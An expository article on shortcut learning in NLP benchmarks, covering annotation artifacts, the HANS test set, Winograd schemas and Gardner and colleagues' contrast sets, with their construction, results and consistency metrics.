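# Contrast sets and competency problems: testing language models for shortcut learning

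## Shortcut learning and why ordinary test sets miss it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to solve a test with a rule that works on the test's data but is not the ability the test's designers meant to measure. For example, a model that is supposed to compare the meanings of two sentences may do well by checking whether one of them contains the word "not". The problem affects image recognition and other fields as well as language. After a series of findings that language models had been scoring well by using shortcuts, Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute for AI and various co-authors proposed two tools to address the problem. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) introduced the contrast set, which is a test item together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. In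 2021 came the competency problem, an idealised task in which no single word predicts the answer by itself.

### Two tasks and the usual way of testing

Many of those findings concern natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The example comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), containing about 570,000 such pairs.

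In sentiment classification, a model predicts whether a text such as a film review is favourable. Gardner and colleagues reproduce one review that says "gags are copious and offbeat humour abounds" but complains that the film never connects with its audience. The correct label is negative, but a model that only counted approving words could easily get it wrong.

Developers train a model on examples with known answers, called training data. The recorded answer for each item is its gold label. Bowman and colleagues collected five votes on the label of each SNLI test item, one from the person who wrote the hypothesis and four from other people, and took any label with at least three votes as gold. They then measured accuracy on items that the model had not seen in training. Developers usually draw test items at random from the same collection as the training items, which gives an i.i.d. (independent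 and identically distributed) test set. A high score on this test set shows that the model has done more than memorise its training examples.

Passing an i.i.d. test set rules out ordinary overfitting but not much else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. It describes the possible rules as nested groups. Some rules fit the training data but fail on an i.i.d. test set, which is ordinary overfitting. Among the rules that pass both, shortcuts fail when the data differ systematically from the training data, while the intended solution keeps working.

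In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit this data: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position. An i.i.d. test set has the same layout, so all three rules pass it. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned to classify by position. People expect a network to learn shape, but nothing in the training data marked shape as the right rule. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the designers intended.

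### Three demonstrations from 2018 and 2019

The early evidence in NLI comes from models that were small by present standards and trained directly on the dataset in question. Although dated, this evidence shaped later work.

NLI is about the relation between two sentences, so a model that sees only one of them should do little better than guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. When they repeated the experiment on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from many genres of speech and writing, the classifier reached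 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on unseen ones, against a baseline of about 35%.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on ten NLI datasets, giving it only the hypothesis from each example. On six of them it did better than always guessing the most common label, and its accuracy on SNLI was 69.0%. They also looked for the "give-away" words behind the SNLI result. In the hypotheses they counted, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping".

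However, not all accuracy above the baseline comes from flaws in the data. The network scored 86.6% on a dataset about the properties of things mentioned in a sentence, partly because it had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues regard this as background knowledge, which is not strictly wrong to use, although using it is hardly inference from a premise.

A hypothesis-only classifier can show that hypotheses contain cues to the label, but not whether a model that sees both sentences uses those cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "Easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "Hard" ones, which it had got wrong. They then ran three strong NLI models of the day on both groups. The best scored 93.4% on the Easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the Hard ones; on the MultiNLI genres seen in training, the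 figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it, since the Easy items may be easier in other ways too. A model that ignored the premise would also score far below 72.7% on the Hard items, which have three possible labels.

A more direct approach is to guess the shortcut and write items on which it gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models were treating shared words as a sign of entailment. They built a test set called HANS around three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before.

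| Suspected rule | Pair on which it misleads | MultiNLI training items that support / contradict it | BERT's accuracy where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| A premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
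| A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of thirty templates. The suspected rule gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. They chose vocabulary that made all the hypotheses plausible, because a model could label a pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" from the implausible hypothesis alone. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

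They trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The strongest was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, which scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test set. On HANS, BERT scored at least 95% wherever the suspected rule gave the right answer. Where the rule misleads, BERT did far worse than chance (see the last column of the table), and the other three models never got above 11%. BERT scored zero on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It did not follow the rule everywhere, though, and was right about half the time on clauses that begin with "if" or "unless".

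The models' mistakes on HANS were almost all on one label, as the suspected rule would produce. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% on a sample of it compared with 97% for three linguists, but their mistakes fell about equally on both labels (75% accuracy on entailments, 77% on the rest). Difficulty alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the models' errors. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. BERT had done well on other tasks that require telling a subject from an object, so it probably had the relevant knowledge, but MultiNLI contained few examples that would have rewarded using it.

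### Where the cues come from

Much of this comes from how people made the datasets. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, wrote the SNLI hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Workers with many captions to get through will find quick ways to do this. For a contradiction, they can write that the person is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in the caption. For an entailment, they can replace "dog" with "animal" or drop words from the caption. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. For a neutral sentence, workers can add a reason or purpose to the caption. This makes the sentence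 longer, and half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns that these habits leave in the data "annotation artifacts".

The instructions probably contributed. Bowman and colleagues showed their workers the two-dogs example above, which already has the generic "animals", the word "outdoors", the missing number and the added purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues think it primed people to write the same way. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues more generally that the bias starts with the instructions that dataset creators write. The source material matters too. Many of SNLI's captions describe photos of dogs, which is probably why "cat" points to a contradiction.

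Models may also learn the writing styles of individual annotators, since a few people often write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They trained BERT without some workers' examples, tested it on those examples and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on five groups of unseen workers. Those questions could simply have been harder, so the researchers also moved a small share of each of the most prolific workers' questions into the training data. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that difficulty alone did not explain the gap. The same step changed very little on MultiNLI, where the cues seem to be mostly habits that many workers share.

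### Why a random split keeps them

Bowman and colleagues put each caption in only one part of SNLI, so no model could see a test premise during training. But they collected the hypotheses for every part in the same way, with the same instructions and the same kind of caption. As a result, Gardner and colleagues point out, "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples in either the training set or the test set. A model that has learned to rule out entailment when it sees "cat" will therefore almost always be right to do so on the test set too.

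In the table above, 2,158 of the 2,419 MultiNLI training items whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis support the shared-words rule, or 89%. A test set drawn at random from the same collection will have roughly the same proportion, so the rule would score about 89% on items of this kind, and a model with a perfect grasp of word order could beat it by only 11 points. Collecting more items in the same way does not help, since a larger sample has the same skew. Checking the items one at a time does not help either, because each of them may be correct and, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, the fault lies in the distribution of the examples.

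### Minimal pairs and Winograd schemas

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under study, to keep unwanted cues out of a comparison. *BLiMP* (2019) tests language models' knowledge of grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. One pair, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses as its illustration, is "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. Topic and vocabulary are practically the same in both sentences, so they cannot determine which one the model prefers.

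*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) used the same device to test understanding. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972. In the best-known schema, a program must work out which object "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. Any clue that does not depend on the swapped word points to the same answer in both versions, so it must be wrong in one of them, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun gets exactly half of the sentences right.

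The protection is incomplete because the swapped word can itself be a clue. Levesque and colleagues knew this and rejected a schema about a racecar and a school bus in which "fast" gave the answer away. Even so, Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection can be solved by word association. For example, if a tree has crashed through a roof and something needs to be "repaired", it is the roof. The best systems' accuracy rose from near chance in a 2016 competition to 90.1% in November 2019. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that lenient scoring had inflated such results. When they gave credit only for getting both versions of a schema right, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, although the score expected from guessing also falls, from 50% to 25%.

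Good schemas are also slow to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the published collection never reached three hundred sentences. Gardner and colleagues, who credit Levesque with the underlying idea, edited existing test items instead of writing new ones from scratch.

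## How a contrast set is built

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets in 2020, editing the test items by hand. In outline, the work has five steps:

1. List the capabilities that the dataset should test. For grammatical parsing, the list might include deciding which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, or how much of a sentence an "and" joins together.
2. Draw items from the finished test set to serve as pivots.
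3. Edit each pivot by hand so that the edit bears on one of the listed capabilities and leaves the rest of the item alone.
4. Give each edited version its own gold label.
5. Check the edits and their labels.

In MATRES, one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide which of two events in a news text happened first. In one pivot, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so she was picked first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events, so it is a label-changing edit. The editors also made a label-preserving edit by moving the "once" clause to the front of the sentence, which changes the order of mention but not the order of events. A model that always predicted that the event mentioned first happened first would get both edited versions right and only the pivot wrong, which is a good reason to count the pivot as part of the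 set.

The share of edits that changed the label varied between datasets. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) re-examined two datasets in *Competency Problems* and found that every edit to a film review had changed the label. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the label had changed only about 43% of the time for the typical word in the edited questions.

### The decision boundary around one item

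A classifier in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label. The border between regions with different labels is its decision boundary. To explain why contrast sets are useful, Gardner and colleagues draw points of two classes on a plane. The true border between the classes is complicated, and a model would need an equally complicated boundary to classify points from the whole plane correctly.

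However, if the annotators' habits leave parts of the plane empty, a much simpler boundary may separate all the remaining points. A random split gives the test data the same gaps, so a model with the simple boundary will score well.

Language varies too much for all the gaps to be filled, so a contrast set fills in only the small area around one test item, called the pivot. If the true border runs through this area and the model's boundary does not, the model will give the same label to points on both sides of the border, and some of its answers will be wrong. Contrast sets around many pivots show the model's local decision boundaries, which are the parts of its boundary close to those test items.

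Let *x* be the pivot and *d*(*x*, *x′*) its distance from another possible input *x′*. For a small number ε, a contrast set consists of *x* and a sample of the inputs for which *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, each with its gold label. On the plane, the sample comes from the points inside a circle of radius ε around the pivot.

There is no agreed way to measure *d* for sentences or photographs, so Gardner and colleagues let experts on the dataset decide what counts as close and which changes are worth making. Two careful teams could therefore build different contrast sets from the same pivot.

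No team can write every input near a pivot. The sets for the ten datasets average between one and five edited versions per pivot. If a model gets one of these wrong and the gold label is correct, the model's decision boundary is wrong near that pivot. A model that gets them all right may still fail on a nearby input that nobody wrote. Gardner and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

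Edits should also be small because a small edit keeps most of the pivot's wording, including any words that happen to correlate with the pivot's label. If the edit changes the label, those words now suggest the wrong answer, so the edit exposes a shortcut based on them, just as swapping a word does in a Winograd schema.

### Three cases

DROP is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that should require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The passages describe American football games, wars and census results. Gardner and colleagues knew of several patterns that made the questions easier than intended. The most frequent answer to "How many" questions was 2, events usually happened in the order in which the passage mentioned them, and many questions needed only one step of reasoning. They made three kinds of edit:

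- *Added reasoning steps.* One question asks how much longer Tom Brady's first touchdown pass was than his last. The edited version compares it with "Hatcher's shortest", so a model has to find all of Hatcher's passes and pick one.
- *Inverted meaning.* The editors changed "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier", or asked "Which countries" instead of "How many countries".
- *Reordered events.* The editors changed the order of two events in the question or the passage, or changed their dates.

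In a sample of 100 edits, 38 added reasoning steps, 37 inverted the meaning and 25 reordered events. One of the reordered passages originally said that the Spanish regained Bahia in the spring of 1625 and repulsed the English at Cadiz that autumn. The question asks which happened first. The edited passage still mentions Cadiz second but moves the battle to "winter the year earlier". This changes the answer from Bahia to Cadiz, so a model that picks the event mentioned first gets it wrong.

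The edits that add a reasoning step are less clear-cut, because they also make the question harder. A model may fail on the longer question because it can't do the extra step, even if it answered the original without a shortcut. A wrong answer after a change of dates is better evidence of a shortcut.

In NLVR2, a model receives two photographs and a sentence and classifies the sentence as true or false of them. The editors could change either the sentence or a picture. One pivot has an image of two chow dogs face to face and a true sentence that describes their colours and poses as similar. The sentence becomes false if "chow dogs" becomes "cats", if "two" becomes "three" or if the dogs are called "differently-colored". The editors also made the original sentence false by replacing a photograph with another from the web. Other edits changed a quantifier, for example from "at least one" to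 "exactly one".

Replacing the picture is a good test of whether a model uses the pictures at all, because a model that judges by the sentence alone has to give the same answer both times. This kind of edit also shows that distance has to be defined loosely, since two photographs of dogs may share almost no pixels. The editors looked for pictures that were close in appearance or in concept, for example replacing a photograph of one dog with a photograph of two.

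The third case comes from grammatical parsing, in which a program works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", because it identifies who the talks would be with. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The editors changed only the words after "with". A parser that uses only "demanded", "talks" and "with" to attach the phrase will analyse both sentences the same way and get one wrong.

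Deciding that way may work well on the data parsers are trained on. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues examined verb-preposition pairs in one collection of parsed sentences used for training. Many of the pairs that also occur in the contrast sets were strongly linked to one of the two analyses, or nearly so. The editors balanced the contrast sets by changing 75 sentences from the verb reading to the noun reading and 75 the other way, so a parser that always chose the verb would be right exactly half of the time.

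These edits were slow to make. The editor first searched for sentences in which the phrase could belong to either word, and dropped those with prepositions such as "of", which almost always goes with a noun. Only a small fraction of the sentences were usable. For each one, the editor had to think of a natural-sounding replacement and then redo the grammatical annotation of that part of the sentence.

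### How long it takes and when to do it

Gardner and colleagues put the average time at 1 to 3 minutes per edited item for most datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours for a thousand items. The table gives the figures for all ten datasets.

| Dataset | What a model has to do | Edited items | Contrast sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs | about 990 | 479 | 30 seconds per sentence, 2 minutes per picture |
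| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a passage | 947 | 623 | 16 hours |
| MC-TACO | Pick plausible answers about when, how long or how often things happen | 646 | 646 | 12 hours |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a passage | 339 | 70 | 16 hours |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 700 | 415 | 35 hours |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim | 217 | 217 | 3 minutes per item |
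| MATRES | Say which of two events came first | 401 | 239 | 25 hours |
| ROPES | Apply a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 974 | 974 | 65 hours |
| IMDb | Decide whether a film review is favourable | 588 | 588 | 70 hours |
| English parsing | Attach a prepositional phrase to the right word | 150 | 150 | 10 to 15 minutes per item |

The hours given in the table include checking. If they are totals for each team, they come to about one minute per edited item for DROP and MC-TACO, four for ROPES and seven for IMDb. The estimate of 1 to 3 minutes is therefore too low for some datasets, especially those with long texts.

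The amount of checking also differed between datasets. For PERSPECTRUM, one person negated each claim and two others labelled the result, which accounts for two of the three minutes. A second annotator verified the BoolQ questions. A single annotator made all the parsing edits.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that dataset authors publish contrast sets with a new dataset. When contrast sets come later, other researchers have already designed models around the original test and may have drawn wrong conclusions from its scores. Knowing how existing models fail may also influence the later edits. Authors who build the sets at the start have to say in advance what would convince them that a model has the intended capabilities.

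Building a contrast set before a dataset is published adds work, and the dataset's creators must choose which capabilities to test before they have seen many models fail. Gardner and colleagues recommend this but could not do it themselves, because all ten of their datasets were already public. They consider late contrast sets worse than early ones but still better than an i.i.d. test set alone.

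The first step can also be difficult. The BoolQ questions came from Google searches, so nobody designed them to test particular capabilities. The editors settled for varied changes to adjectives, people and events. For example, they changed a question about whether the president lives in the White House to one about whether George Washington did. It is harder to say what a model lacks when it fails on these edits than when it fails on the parsing edits.

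### Why the editors do not consult a model

Some researchers use a model to build difficult tests, either by removing items it gets right or by asking people to write items it gets wrong. Gardner and colleagues advise against this for contrast sets because they think an editor who sees a model's answers will tailor the edits to that model's peculiarities, even unintentionally. They do allow editors to try a model on a handful of early edits to find out which capabilities deserve the most time.

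Later evidence mostly supports them. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, removing the items that were easy for that model. The stronger the filtering model, the lower other models generally scored. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

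However, the filtered tests did not rank models reliably. The ranking changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of items whose labels the human annotators had disagreed about.

Removing items differs from editing them, so this is only indirect evidence about contrast sets. Phang and colleagues also tested two datasets that people had written to defeat particular models, which is closer to editing with access to a model. The targeted models' scores again fell the most, but two datasets are too few for a firm conclusion. However, editors who work without a model may spend hours on changes that every model handles easily.

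Contrast sets are built without using a model, which is one way they differ from adversarial examples. To make an adversarial example, a researcher looks for a change to an input that makes a particular model change its answer even though the right answer stays the same. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage sometimes has this effect. The label-changing edits in a contrast set can expose the opposite mistake, in which a model keeps its answer although the right answer has changed.

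A contrast set example can look like an adversarial example when the edit preserves the label. The reordered sentence about Colonel Collins has the same gold label as its pivot, as an adversarial example would. But an example is adversarial only in relation to a model that it fools. The editors did not choose the Collins sentence because it fooled a model, and it belongs in the contrast set whether or not any model gets it wrong.

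### Expert and crowd editors

Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's creators to do the editing, because they know best what it should test and may find this hard to explain to crowd workers. They also argue that editing takes little work compared with making the dataset. But creators who overlooked a gap when they designed a dataset may overlook it again when they edit, and a few experts cannot produce as many edits as a crowd.

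Experts and crowd workers edited the same film reviews, so their edits can be compared fairly directly. The crowd edits came first. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers on Mechanical Turk to edit 2,500 IMDb reviews, partly to produce new training data. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 97%. Two workers edited each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily.

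In pilot studies an edit took about five minutes, and the workers earned $0.65 for each. Kaushik and colleagues inspected all the edited reviews and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. They then randomly chose one edited version of each review to keep. Some workers changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Others made praise sarcastic by putting quotation marks around words such as "realistic", or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic.

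The two workers who edited the same review seldom changed the same places. On average, both had changed about a quarter of the places that at least one of them had changed. The overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16% for the longest ones. So a review usually has no single smallest edit for everyone to find, even with clear instructions to avoid unnecessary changes.

Whether an edit counts as small also depends on the length of the text. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the crowd's edits were from the originals, relative to length. The average distance was 0.14 for film reviews but 0.42 for a similar set of edited NLI sentences, which are only about eight tokens long. The smallest edit is not always the best. When *CREST* used a program to make the edits, smaller changes produced less fluent text and were less likely to result in the intended label.

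The crowd's edits exposed a simple shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which only weighs the words in a review, on 1,707 original reviews. It scored 80.0% on original test reviews but 51.0% on the edited ones, no better than guessing, apparently because it relied on words the workers had left unchanged. BERT, trained on the same reviews, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. But the editing also left detectable traces. A version of BERT trained to tell edited reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time.

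Three annotators on Gardner's team then made their own edits to the 488 test reviews and 100 others. They judged that models did about equally well on the two versions and concluded that crowdsourcing may work for tasks that are easy to explain. Later results show a larger difference. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sentences from original IMDb reviews, and Treviso and colleagues trained a different model on full reviews.

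| Test reviews | Howard and colleagues | Treviso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2% | 91.1% |
| Edited by crowd workers | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| Edited by experts | 86.9% | 88.5% |

If tested only on the crowd's edits, both models would have seemed to handle edited reviews with little or no trouble. Wrong labels probably do not explain the lower scores on the experts' edits, because members of Gardner's team labelled a sample of those edits almost as accurately as the originals. The experts may have left more misleading wording in place. In one review, they changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy" but kept the remark that the film "got a bad review in the paper". A few such examples are not enough to confirm this explanation, and neither of the later studies examined what the experts had done differently.

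## Scoring contrast sets, and what the first ten showed

The simplest way to score a model on contrast sets is to compare its accuracy on the edited items with its accuracy on the original test set. Gardner and colleagues reported this but put more weight on contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the pivot.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

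Suppose a task has two labels and 100 pairs, each consisting of a pivot and a version with a label-changing edit. A model that ignores the edit gives both items in a pair the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. It therefore gets 100 of the 200 items right but no whole pair. A model that guesses at random also gets about 100 items right, but it gets both items right in about 25 pairs. The first model has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 0%, while the second has an accuracy of about 50% and a consistency of about 25%.

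Accuracy also limits how consistent a model can be. Johnson and Marasović (2023) work out the limits for pairs in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* A model with *a* right answers on *n* pairs answers both questions correctly in at most *a*/2 pairs and at least *a* − *n* (or none, if *a* is smaller than *n*). With 75% accuracy on 100 pairs, or 150 right answers, it could get both right in 50 to 75 pairs.

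Winograd schemas can test whether scoring whole pairs removes undeserved credit. Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the part of each sentence that contains the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", which should not be enough to answer from because it does not mention the trophy or the suitcase. On sentences that people had already screened for word associations, RoBERTa still got 59.9% right when each sentence was scored separately. It got both versions right in 25.0% of the schemas, which is exactly chance.

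"Consistency" also commonly means how far a model's answers agree with one another. For example, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) computes a score that is 1 if all answers in a set agree and 0 if they are all different. Agreement is desirable when the right answer stays the same. But after a label-changing edit, a model that repeated its answer would have perfect agreement and a contrast consistency of zero.

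### The results from 2020

For each of the ten datasets, Gardner and colleagues took a model that was at or near the state of the art at the time, trained it on the ordinary training data, and tested it on the original test set and the edited items. Most of the models used a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. The last column of the table gives the average number of items in a contrast set, including the pivot.

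| Dataset | Model | Original test score | Score on edited items | Consistency | Items per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| IMDb | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 2 |
| MATRES | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 2.7 |
| English parsing | Biaffine parser with ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 2 |
| DROP | MTMSN (based on BERT) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 2.5 |
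| Quoref | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 2.7 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 2 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| MC-TACO | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 2 |

Every model did worse on the edited items, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. On seven of the datasets, the models got every item right in fewer than 41% of the sets. The best results were on IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, where Gardner and colleagues thought existing models already handled the targeted phenomena relatively well.

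They warn against comparing the rows, because the models, edits and dataset sizes all differ. The scoring rules also differ. On MC-TACO, a model gets credit for a question only if it judges all the candidate answers correctly, which helps explain the very low scores. DROP and Quoref are scored by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the gold answer. To calculate consistency, they counted an answer to a DROP, Quoref or ROPES question as right if its F1 score was above 0.8.

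The choice of pivots also affects how large the drop in accuracy appears. The parser correctly attached about 79% of all prepositions in the original data, but only 64.7% of those in the pivots, which the editor had picked because they were ambiguous. It scored 46.0% on the edited sentences. This is 33 points below its score on all prepositions, but 14 of those points come from the choice of pivots.

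### The parsing errors, pair by pair

The parsing result is the easiest to analyse because every set is a pair and the preposition has only two reasonable places to attach. The published percentages correspond to 97 correct originals, 69 correct edited sentences and 26 fully correct pairs, out of 150 pairs. The model therefore got only the original right in 71 pairs, only the edited sentence right in 43, and neither right in 10.

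| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 26 | 71 | 97 |
| Original wrong | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Total | 69 | 81 | 150 |

If the parser's errors on the original sentences had been independent of its errors on the edited ones, it would have got both sentences right in about 45 pairs (97 × 69 / 150). It did so in 26, not far above 16, the minimum possible given the two totals. In 114 pairs, or 76%, it got exactly one sentence right. A parser that attaches the preposition the same way whatever noun follows produces this pattern.

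Gardner and colleagues give the same explanation. They suggest that for a combination such as "demanded talks with", the parser tends to attach the "with" phrase to the same word each time, either the verb or the noun.

The parser's preference must have varied from sentence to sentence, because it got 97 of the originals right, and always choosing the verb would have got only 75. When it got only one sentence of a pair right, it was more often the original (71 pairs) than the edited version (43). This makes sense if the parser had learned which choice was usual for particular combinations of words, since the original test sentences come from the same collections as its training data.

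The film reviews show a similar pattern at much higher accuracy. BERT's two scores on IMDb add up to 178%, so if it had never got both versions of a review wrong, it would have got both right in 78.0% of pairs. The reported figure is 77.8%. (The small mismatch suggests that the scores don't all come from exactly the same reviews.) Nearly all of BERT's failures were therefore pairs in which it gave both versions the same label.

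Johnson and Marasović turn the comparison with chance into a score, which they call relative consistency. Suppose that a model's *a* right answers fell at random among the 2*n* items of *n* pairs. There are C(2*n*, *a*) ways for this to happen, where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *m*. The number of ways that produce exactly *c* whole pairs is

C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*).

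The first factor counts the ways to choose which pairs are fully correct, and the second counts the ways to choose which pairs have one right answer. The third accounts for the fact that either item in each of the latter pairs could be the right one. Relative consistency is the share of all possible arrangements of the right answers that have no more fully correct pairs than the model achieved. For example, two right answers can fall among two pairs in six ways, of which two produce a fully correct pair and four do not. A model with one fully correct pair would have a relative consistency of 100%, and a model with none would have 67%.

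The parser's relative consistency is close to zero. RoBERTa's consistency on ROPES was almost the same as the parser's (17.6% against 17.3%), but its relative consistency was 97.8%. Its accuracy was only about 40%, so it would not get both answers right in many pairs by chance.

High relative consistency is less impressive than it looks. RoBERTa got both items right in 171 of the 974 ROPES pairs, when about 156 would be expected by chance. On PERSPECTRUM its relative consistency was 97.6%, but it also got 171 pairs right there, only three more than expected by chance. The ROPES comparison is also uneven, because the accuracy figures require an exact match and the consistency figure does not.

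The formula assumes that all items are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic. If some pairs are easier than others, right answers will cluster in the easy pairs, and a model will get both items right in more pairs than the formula predicts. This could explain some of the high values, but it makes the parser's low value more surprising.

### Sets of different sizes

Consistency scores for sets of different sizes are not comparable, because a larger set gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets 90% of items right and its errors are independent, it gets every item right in 81% of pairs, 66% of sets of four and 53% of sets of six. Errors in the gold labels have the same effect. If one label in twenty is wrong, a model that always gave the truly correct answer would complete about 90% of pairs but only 74% of sets of six.

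BoolQ looks like an exception. It has 339 edited questions in 70 sets, or almost six items per set counting the pivot, but its consistency of 59.0% is the third highest in the table. Independent errors would have given about 17%. Errors within a set are probably not independent, since the questions share a passage, but a simpler explanation may be that the figure counts each edited question as a pair with its original. In that case, independent errors would give 61%. The arithmetic fits this explanation, since 200 out of 339 is 59.0%, while no whole number of sets out of 70 gives that percentage (41 sets are 58.6% and 42 are 60.0%). However, Gardner and colleagues describe the figure as a share of whole sets, so this is only a guess from the numbers.

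Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, use a score that makes sets of different sizes easier to compare. They choose a number *k*, calculate the share of all *k*-item groups within a set in which the model gets every item right, and average this share over all sets. A model that gets five items right in a set of six scores 83% for *k* = 1, 67% for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 6. Johnson and Marasović recommend going back to pairs where possible, with one item that has the feature under study and one that lacks it.

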